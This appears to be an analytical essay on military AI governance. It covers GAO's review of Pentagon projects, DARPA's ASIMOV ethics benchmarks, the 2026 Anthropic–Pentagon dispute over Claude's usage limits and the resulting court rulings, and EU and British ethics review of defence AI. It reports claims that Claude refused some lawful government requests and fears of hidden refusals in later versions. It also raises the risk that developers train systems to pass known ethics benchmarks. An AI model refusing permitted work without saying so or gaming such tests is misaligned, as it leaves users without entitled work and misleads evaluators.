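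Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so GAO examined fewer than 3 per cent of them. If GAO had drawn the ten at random, four answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. GAO did not choose them at random, so even that wide range is unreliable. Officials also described their own work and may have made it sound better than it was.

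The survey's sample is small, but it is enough to show that some projects went ahead without requirements that matched the tenets, five years after Hicks issued them. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that officials interpreted the guidance unevenly, so a score based on their answers would be unreliable even in a larger survey.

### Measuring ethical performance

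DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is meant to replace such impressions with measurements. In December 2024 DARPA announced seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. They were to develop benchmarks, using the 2022 Responsible AI plan as a guide, not build weapons.

The programme aims to measure both how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. A lone tank in open desert would be an easy case, but it would be much harder if the tank were beside a hospital and its wounded crew were climbing out. Researchers could vary such details in simulation and record when a system stops following its commander's intent or the law of war.

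Scores of this kind could provide a stated level of performance, which the ethical principles and Directive 3000.09 both lack. But people must first agree on the right action in each scenario, and a number can hide their disagreement. Developers who know the scenarios may also train their software to pass them, and a high score would then be weak evidence of how the weapon behaves in an unfamiliar village.

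### Whether review delays weapons

Hegseth argues that committees and staff procedures slow the Pentagon down while rivals advance. The 2022 plan is based on the opposite idea, that review speeds adoption. Owen Daniels of CSET goes further. He told Military Times that responsible AI should be "considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing shows users what a system can and cannot do.

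Some evidence suggests that review causes delay. Security approval can take more than a year, and in MeriTalk's survey 43 per cent of the technology leaders named governance and compliance among the top reasons AI projects stall. The survey is weak evidence because it records opinions rather than lost time. Almost as many, 39 per cent, blamed a lack of money, and slightly more blamed poor planning for cybersecurity.

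The survey can also support the other side. Only 27 per cent of the organisations had an approved framework for governing AI, so some projects may have stalled because nobody knew which rules applied. More staff in the Responsible AI Division could shorten such delays. The problems that arose while the working council was not meeting also suggest this.

The evidence that trust speeds adoption is also limited. GAO's comparison with leading companies shows that companies can test frequently and still develop products quickly, but those companies may be quick for other reasons, such as better engineers or simpler products. The plan asserted that trust would speed adoption, and GAO largely accepted that view without measuring the effect. People can also adopt a tool quickly because they trust it too much, as some Centcom staff apparently did with Maven before the strike on the school at Minab.

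Much of the disagreement is about timing. If a review starts when a weapon is otherwise finished, any fault it finds will delay the weapon, and managers will want to weaken the review. The same reviewers could have found the fault during design, when it was cheap to fix. The Pentagon could learn more by comparing similar projects that began testing early and late, counting both the months to first use and the faults that users later found. This comparison would require officials to record such lessons, and GAO found no Pentagon policy requiring them to do so for AI purchases.

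## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon's response

A supplier can also restrict how armed forces use AI by writing limits into the contract. Anthropic kept two such limits on its model Claude after the Pentagon told it to drop all limits. The government responded by declaring the company a risk to national security, and the courts have not made a final ruling on whether the declaration was lawful.

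### The original terms

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Pentagon security officials spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for top secret work. From March 2025 agencies used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, and that July the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

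Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says it also allowed weapons development. But the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning the use of fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the policy and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

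### From the demand to the ban

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy then required all the Pentagon's AI contracts to include an "any lawful use" term, which forbids suppliers from restricting military uses that the law permits. Anthropic gave way on most points. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which retells a New York Times report, says the company cut 25 pages of restrictions to the two limits.

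Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with the Pentagon's Emil Michael. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But trust suffered when an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState, press reports in the court file identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael thought the company was questioning a use that its contract clearly allowed. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and the court record does not show what had worried the executive.

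On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the military needs it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him the power to do that. The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February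 and reportedly used Claude to help prepare the targets.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Michael. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the email, in which Michael asked for only one more change, to a clause on bulk collection of data. Anthropic's draft allowed collection "only as permitted under" the law, and Michael wanted "in accordance with" the law. The first phrase arguably requires a law that permits the collection, while the second may require only that no law forbids it.

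On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had issued designations against Anthropic under two laws, so the company filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations on 26 March. In Washington, an appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court gave less weight to the risk to one company's finances than to the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war.

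The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
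| Court and date | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Was it retaliation for free speech? | Yes | No |

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, partly because Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. The procedure was also irregular, because Pentagon rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes.

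The D.C. Circuit decided the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the law requires no bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions". On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting the department's contract terms, not for campaigning on AI safety, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

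Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. She thought this law also required malicious intent.

The majority's reading covers far more than Anthropic's two limits. Developers generally train commercial models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could treat almost any AI supplier as a risk on the same grounds. Anthropic made a similar point on 13 October, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and complained that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek,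 *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

### The letter to contractors

In mid-July 2026 the Air Force told several of the largest defence contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, 180 days after the March order. Companies that missed the deadline could lose Pentagon business. About a month later, officials told the same contractors that they did not have to remove the products from Air Force systems immediately, but that this could change with the litigation.

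The September ruling allows the Pentagon to enforce the ban again. The law firm Steptoe expects the Pentagon to press its earlier instructions (*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that contractors who rely on Claude face legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic wins (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In September, the Pentagon was already preparing to move its classified AI work to other suppliers.

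### The government's argument

The government's most basic argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public has no such power over a company's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argues that it cannot reasonably become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The problem would grow with the number of suppliers, since a headquarters that used five models might have to follow five companies' rules, none of which Congress had approved.

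Officials also argued that a tool that might refuse an order is dangerous in war. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had found in 2025 that Claude refused some of its requests. PJ Media reports that the appeal record also describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Soldiers could die if Claude refused a request during an operation. Michael added that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to phone the company for an exception to one of the limits. If so, a commander might have to wait for the company's answer while under attack.

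The appeals judges accepted that a supplier can make a military system unreliable even if it is honest and its principles are sincere.

The evidence for the danger is weaker than the argument for it. The health agency was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Michael had also told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the government dropped that claim. Anthropic cannot change a model or switch it off after delivering it.

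Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly build its moral judgements into a future version. The Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it, which should reduce that risk, but no test can rule out a hidden refusal. The risk would be greater if the Pentagon adopted new models within 30 days, as Hegseth wants, because testers would have less time to find hidden refusals.

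### The company's argument

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. Amodei told Michael in January that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Suppliers of other equipment set similar limits. For example, a helicopter manufacturer states how much the aircraft can carry, and people don't regard this as a veto over the air force.

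The comparison works for the limit on weapons, at least while the models are unreliable. It works less well for surveillance, where the objection may be that a model is too good at compiling files on millions of people. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but he mainly argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. An agency might lawfully hold travel records, buy location data and read public posts. No official has time to combine these for every citizen, but a model could do it quickly without breaking the rules that apply to each source.

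The term "any lawful use" therefore gives less protection than it seems to, because the law does not ban autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite or waive Directive 3000.09. Supporters of the term can answer that Congress should fill these gaps. In principle, a law would be better than a contract because it would bind every supplier and every agency. But Congress has not yet passed the proposed rules on autonomous weapons, and until it does, a contract may be the only limit set from outside the Pentagon.

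Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyers also told the appeals court that if Claude did not meet the Pentagon's needs, it could simply stop buying it without branding the company a threat. This seems right for the Pentagon's direct contracts. The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin found that the rules could apply to subcontractors too, and that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo.

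Anthropic's case is weakest on enforcement. The company told the court that it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could not have known whether officials respected its limits. The limits might have deterred officials who worried about breaking a contract, but they could not have stopped anyone determined to ignore them.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He added that the Pentagon already reflected both principles in law and policy.

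On paper this resembles what Anthropic wanted, but Anthropic's limits would have applied even to uses the law allowed. Limits that follow existing law and policy can change whenever the government changes that law or policy. Trump has since ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09.

OpenAI also relied on what Amodei called a "safety layer" in a leaked message to his staff. He dismissed it as "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor. A technical barrier could in principle do more than Anthropic's contract terms, because it could block a request. But if it blocked a lawful request, OpenAI would be doing what the appeals court later described as manipulation.

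Google, which left Project Maven after its staff protested, now works with the Pentagon again. Google and the other current suppliers have presumably accepted the "any lawful use" term, because Hegseth made it compulsory. Hegseth told Amodei in February that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. But some of their employees share those concerns, and OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

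### The supplier rules in NSPM-11

Trump took a similar approach in NSPM-11, his memorandum of 5 June 2026, which told all national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's AI policy. This penalty is milder than Anthropic's, because ending a contract does not in itself stop other contractors from using a company's products. It also gives companies some warning, since it applies to repeated conduct. But it covers intelligence agencies, whose work is closest to Anthropic's limit on surveillance.

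Officials could also use the memorandum's requirements that AI be reliable and controllable to argue against a supplier's limits, on the grounds that a model trained to refuse lawful tasks is neither. Anthropic could reply that a model that makes fatal mistakes in an autonomous weapon is not reliable either.

The Biden-era memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced came with a framework that, according to EPIC, prohibited some uses of AI and required extra scrutiny of others. EPIC says Trump put nothing similar in its place. This change came three months after the government punished Anthropic for insisting on a shorter list of forbidden uses.

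### Competition as an argument for and against the ban

The "any lawful use" term comes from a strategy that describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". On that view, a supplier's limits put American forces at a disadvantage because Chinese forces do not face them. If American companies withhold their best models from autonomous weapons, American forces may have to fight with worse ones.

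Premise 3 of this argument, that the change will affect the relative position, is questionable. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either of the forbidden purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would not have hindered its plans at first. They could have done so later, if models grew reliable enough for autonomous weapons and Anthropic still refused. Both sides could have dealt with that by agreeing to review the limits every year.

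Officials soon used competition as an argument against the ban as well. In April, a month after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds weaknesses in software. The National Security Agency has since tested it on American military networks and used it to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A senior official who had recently left the government said giving up Mythos completely would be similar to "unilateral disarmament". Cameron Stanley used the same phrase to argue against slowing AI development.

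The competitive argument is stronger here. American experts think China may be six months or less behind in the most advanced models, and Chinese hackers have already broken into American communications networks. Losing Mythos would also deprive the agency of a tool it already uses, while Anthropic's two limits rule out uses the Pentagon says it does not plan. But tests of whether Mythos can break into well-protected foreign networks were still under way, so its value for attack was uncertain.

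Lin saw the government's interest in Mythos as further evidence that it did not really fear sabotage by Anthropic. The government could answer that testing a model under close supervision is different from depending on it in battle. That distinction would justify keeping Claude out of some combat systems but hardly explains why Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using it.

The ban could also weaken the American position by discouraging suppliers. Technology trade associations told Lin that the ban had made it harder for their members to offer the government the newest commercial products. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials urged the full appeals court to rehear the case. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026).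 So far the largest AI companies have not stayed away, as the Pentagon's expanded list of suppliers for classified networks shows.

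## Ethics screening in the European Defence Fund and British military AI policy

The European Union tries to limit military AI as a funder, rather than as a seller like Anthropic, by checking the ethics of weapons projects before paying for them. Britain leaves most of these checks to the organisations that develop and use the AI. The EU and Britain are both under pressure to move faster. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO's leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, under which members should generally adopt new technology within 24 months. Applicants to the European Defence Fund wait about a year for their grants, and their projects then last about three years on average.

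### Why the European Union pays for defence research

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) set up the European Defence Fund for 2021 to 2027. The fund is meant to make Europe's defence industry more competitive and so support "strategic autonomy", roughly the ability to act without depending on others. The preamble begins with instability in neighbouring regions, without naming a rival, and then turns to the rising cost of equipment and the need for "non-dependency on non-Union sources".

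Russia became much more prominent after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The European Commission's *The European Defence Fund* (2025), a report to the EU's other institutions, cites lessons from the war as a reason for "faster, leaner processes". The factsheet *EDF 2025 Call Results* also uses Russia's aggression to justify the latest round of grants.

Russia's war makes premise 2, that falling behind would do serious harm, easier to accept than it was in the case of competition with Japanese computers. The war explains why Europe needs weapons, but it doesn't explain why European companies must make them. Many of the outside suppliers are American, so the argument for autonomy is partly about reliance on an ally, though that can still be a military problem. The Commission notes that Europe was already short of aircraft for very large cargo when the Antonov transport fleet became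 unavailable.

The Commission first proposed €13 billion for the European Defence Fund, but governments and Parliament settled on about €8 billion. The EU later added €1.5 billion for strategic technologies, raising the legal total to €9.453 billion, but about €2.2 billion has gone to other programmes. That leaves €7.3 billion, or around €1 billion a year, which is less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's 2024 budget for research, development, test and evaluation. Two-thirds of the legal total is for developing products and one-third is for research.

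Companies want far more money than the fund has. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 24.9.2025 establishing the list of proposals* (2025) awarded grants to 60 of the 295 proposals in the 2024 round. Another 23 met every criterion, but the money had run out. In the 2025 round, 57 of 410 proposals were successful.

No project had finished by June 2025, so the evidence for premise 3, that the money changes Europe's position, comes mostly from earlier EU programmes. One of these helped develop an uncrewed ground vehicle that Ukraine now uses to clear minefields, evacuate the wounded and carry supplies. Ukrainian forces also use threat-recognition software from another project.

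### How a proposal passes or fails

The ethics procedure takes place before the Commission signs a funding agreement.

1. The companies and institutes behind a proposal assess its ethics themselves, using the Commission's questionnaire.
2. The Commission screens the proposal with the help of independent experts. They can clear it, clear it with conditions or withhold clearance.
3. If they withhold clearance, the proposal goes to a fuller ethics assessment.
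4. The Commission writes any conditions into the funding agreement. It must reject a proposal that it considers ethically unacceptable.

Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, explains that applicants must list which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous, and consider whether its AI could make it indiscriminate. If software will support human decisions, they must explain how people will keep "meaningful control" over the most important parts of the process. They must also consider risks during and after deployment.

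The ethics review is a stronger check than the Pentagon's ethical principles because a project that fails it can be refused money. But the review applies only to EU money, so a government whose project fails can still pay for the weapon from its own budget.

### The bar on some autonomous weapons

The European Defence Fund may not support lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over choosing and attacking targets in strikes against humans. It may still fund early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The United States has no such ban and instead requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons.

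The European Parliament added the bar on funding lethal autonomous weapons. The Commission's draft mentioned weapons without human control only in its preamble, which made their funding subject to developments in international law. Parliament's first version covered any lethal autonomous weapon that lacked meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets. The final text covers only weapons for which meaningful human control over strikes against humans is not possible.

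Even with those changes, a weapon that hunts tanks without supervision may be eligible, although a tank usually has people inside. A drone that can attack without supervision may also be eligible if it has a mode in which an operator approves each target, because human control is then possible. The regulation's list of definitions does not include "meaningful human control" or "strikes against humans", so the Commission and its experts have to interpret both.

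Turek, a lawyer writing in a personal capacity for the campaign group Article 36, still considers the bar an important precedent. All 27 member states voted for the regulation, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. She wants EU officials to explain publicly how they apply the test. That would be useful, since companies and other governments would learn more from a few worked examples than from the phrase.

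### Six full assessments in three years

The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025) gives figures for the first three rounds, from 2021 to 2023.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Proposals received | 514 |
| Proposals that went through ethics screening | 142 |
| Full ethics assessments | 6 |

Most proposals never reached the screening, presumably because they had already failed on other grounds. About 4 per cent of those screened went on to a full assessment. The Commission's summary of the procedure doesn't give the number of conditional clearances or the outcome of the six assessments.

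A low figure could mean that companies know the rules and avoid proposals that would break them. It could also mean that the screening is lenient, or that applicants describe their projects in reassuring terms. An outsider would need to see some of the applicants' answers and the experts' assessments of them to tell which explanation is right.

The three rounds led to 162 projects, 20 more than the number of proposals screened. Officials may have counted the two figures on different dates, or some applicants may have reported no ethical issues and skipped screening. In the second case, nobody else would look at the ethics of a project unless its applicants reported an issue.

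Conditions in a funding agreement work only if someone checks that they are met. Under some projects' security rules, the Commission has no automatic access to documents and results. Its project officers described this as a considerable challenge, though they were talking about monitoring in general, not ethics.

The fund also does not pay for the production or use of weapons. If the invented drone had been a European project, with an operator confirming every target, it would probably have passed the ethics screening. The update that removed the operator's confirmation came later, when soldiers were already using the drone, and the EU would have had no say in it.

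### Criticism from the Ombudsman and campaigners

The European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave, found that the Commission relied largely on what expert reviewers reported about themselves and did not systematically check their investments or family interests (*Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts*, December 2024). The Ombudsman's staff read nine internal notes on possible conflicts, and only two contained a systematic assessment. In all nine cases, however, the Commission had removed the expert from at least the proposal concerned.

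The EU usually publishes the names of experts who assess grant proposals, but not for the European Defence Fund. In its reply to the inquiry, the European Commission argued that secrecy protects the experts from pressure and that anyone who knew their names might link them to particular projects. Representatives of the member states receive the list every year. This is a reasonable argument for withholding names, but the European Ombudsman has also pointed out that the results of the ethics screenings are not public. The Commission could publish the number of proposals it refused and the kinds of conditions it set without naming any expert or company.

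The Commission has since improved its records. It now asks experts to give reasons when a possible conflict comes up. The new Ombudsman, Anjinho (2025), thanked the Commission in July 2025 for "genuine efforts".

The European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT) is much more critical. With the Centre Delàs, a peace research institute, it studied six projects from the 2021 round. ENAAT (2025) found no evidence that the ethical checks met international obligations and accused arms industry lobbyists of having too much influence over which projects were selected. Its page *Opacity and ethical shortfalls in first EDF projects* calls the sample representative, but six projects are too few to judge the whole fund. ENAAT also campaigns against the arms trade, and a lack of public evidence does not prove that the checks were poor.

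In May 2024, ENAAT asked for the documents on legal and ethical review for all 101 projects from the first two rounds. Its *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund* records that the group appealed the following month for three documents that officials had not released. The regulation requires the ethics procedures to be "as transparent as possible". By that standard, a total of 142 screenings and six assessments is too little information about three years' work.

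### Where the year goes

Figures in the interim evaluation show how long applicants waited after each year's calls closed.

| Year of calls | Days from closing date to results | Days from results to signed grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 223 | 147 | 370 |
| 2022 | 211 | 175 | 386 |
| 2023 | 176 | 213 | 389 |

The Commission chose winners 47 days faster, but signing the grants took 66 days longer, so the whole process slowed down slightly. The evaluation attributes the slower signing mainly to two tasks. Governments have to agree on security rules for each project, and for development projects they also have to promise part of the money. Some projects still lacked their national funding several years after they began. Others lost 10 to 18 months waiting for permission to send documents between member states.

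Nobody has published a separate figure for the ethics review. Smaller companies complained of unexpected costs when their proposals went through it, which matters to a firm with few staff. But the review led to only six full assessments in three years, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of delay, and abolishing it would probably save little time.

The laws passed since then mostly deal with other obstacles. Clapp's briefing for the European Parliament, *The interim evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025), reports that the evaluation praised cross-border cooperation but warned about cumbersome procedures. In December 2025 Parliament voted 519 to 119 for a "mini-omnibus" amending several spending programmes at once (European Parliament, *Incentivising defence-related investments in the EU budget*, 2025). The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (European Union, 2025), took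 effect on 23 December and also opened the EU's platform for strategic technologies to defence (The Brussels Times, *EU expands strategic technology funding to include defence sector*).

The law now lets Ukrainian companies take part in the fund on terms agreed with the EU. It also lets member states move some of their other EU money into the fund, and this money may cover the full cost of prototypes and tests. The fund's basic rate is 20 per cent for prototypes and 80 per cent for tests, and governments or companies must find the rest. Full funding could therefore shorten one of the longest delays. The law did not change the articles on ethics and autonomous weapons.

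In June 2025 the Commission proposed a larger package, the Defence Readiness Omnibus, which would give authorities 60 days to decide on permits for defence projects such as new factories. The package was also meant to simplify the fund.

A single ethics review would work less well if development were faster. The review suits a three-year project with a fixed plan, because the experts can read what the consortium intends to build. But the Commission admires the way Ukrainian companies change their products in response to constant feedback from soldiers. If a design changes every few weeks, the Commission must either review it again or accept that its approval was for an earlier version.

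### Britain's targets for speed

Britain left the EU before the fund began and has its own plan, the *Strategic Defence Review* of June 2025. Three outside reviewers wrote it, led by the former NATO secretary general George Robertson. They treated Russia as an immediate threat and used Ukraine as their main example of how quickly drones, data and software are changing war. They wanted the armed forces to innovate at a wartime pace and shift rapidly towards AI and autonomy. The government accepted all 62 of their recommendations.

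The review set a time limit for signing contracts, which depends on what the Ministry of Defence is buying.

| Purchase | Target time to contract |
|---|---|
| Major equipment, such as ships and aircraft, designed for later upgrades | 2 years |
| Upgrades to existing equipment | 1 year |
| New commercial technology | 3 months |

The Ministry of Defence is to spend at least 10 per cent of its equipment budget on novel technologies each year. A new body, UK Defence Innovation, has a protected budget of £400 million. The ministry also plans to spend more than £1 billion on a "digital targeting web", due in 2027, which will connect sensors, commanders and weapons. It has a similar purpose to Maven in the United States.

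These targets are easy to check, but they measure spending and paperwork. A contract can be signed within three months for a product that soldiers cannot use or that fails under jamming. The reviewers' case for hurrying is still stronger than one based on a parade or a forecast, because the war in Ukraine shows what a long war does to an army that cannot replace or update its equipment.

A three-month limit also leaves little time for ethical review before purchase. Most of the review has to happen afterwards, and British policy is designed for that.

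### Joint Service Publication 936

The ministry issued Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. This internal directive applies to all the ministry's uses of AI, from office software to weapons. It turns five ethical principles from 2022 into duties for particular people. The principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm.

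Each major part of the ministry, such as the Army or the equipment organisation, must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how it applies the directive. Project teams assess the ethical risks of their AI and keep reviewing them from the first plans until the system leaves service. More serious risks must be approved by more senior people.

This arrangement has a clear advantage over the European one, because responsibility continues after the money has been spent. If engineers retrain the drone's software, a named officer is still answerable for the risk. But that officer belongs to an organisation that wants the drone, and may be under orders to buy it within months. The Commission's ethics experts have less reason to favour a project, though they review it only once.

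Legal review is separate, and international law requires Britain to carry it out because it has ratified Additional Protocol I. British policy also rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", and ministers can change the policy without a vote in Parliament.

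Two parliamentary inquiries have examined parts of this system. In one, a House of Lords committee found that the government had not kept its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible" in practice. *Proceed with Caution*, the committee's December 2023 report, asked for an official definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined to adopt one, which makes it harder for Parliament to establish which projects need the closest attention.

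The House of Commons Defence Committee, which reported in January 2025, was more worried that the ministry was moving too slowly. The committee found a gap between what the ministry said about AI and what it was doing, with weaknesses in skills, data and computing. Neither inquiry could show whether the directive works, because the Lords reported eleven months before it appeared and the Commons committee only two months after.

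### Who can say no, and when

| | European Defence Fund | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Main time of ethical review | Before funding | During development and use |
| Who does it | The Commission, with outside experts | Project teams and senior officers |
| Who can refuse | The Commission, which can withhold EU money | The officials, officers or ministers who must accept the risk |
| Later changes to the software | Outside the review once the grant ends | The project must reassess the risk |
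| Cost in time | Part of a process of about a year | Depends on the project and its level of risk |

Everyone loses least if reviewers reject a project before it is funded, because nobody has built anything yet. But reviewers also know least at that stage. An applicant can promise that people will stay in control, but experts cannot tell from a proposal whether a tired operator will approve every target the software suggests. Reviewers can study that during development and use, but by then refusing the weapon would mean giving up something the armed forces have already paid for and may be waiting to use.

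A European government could combine the two methods when it buys a weapon developed with the fund's money. It could ask for the original self-assessment, check it against test results, and repeat the check after major updates. The Commission and the consortium would have to share the assessment with the buyer. Member states already complain that they cannot see full project proposals, even when they are expected to help pay for the work.
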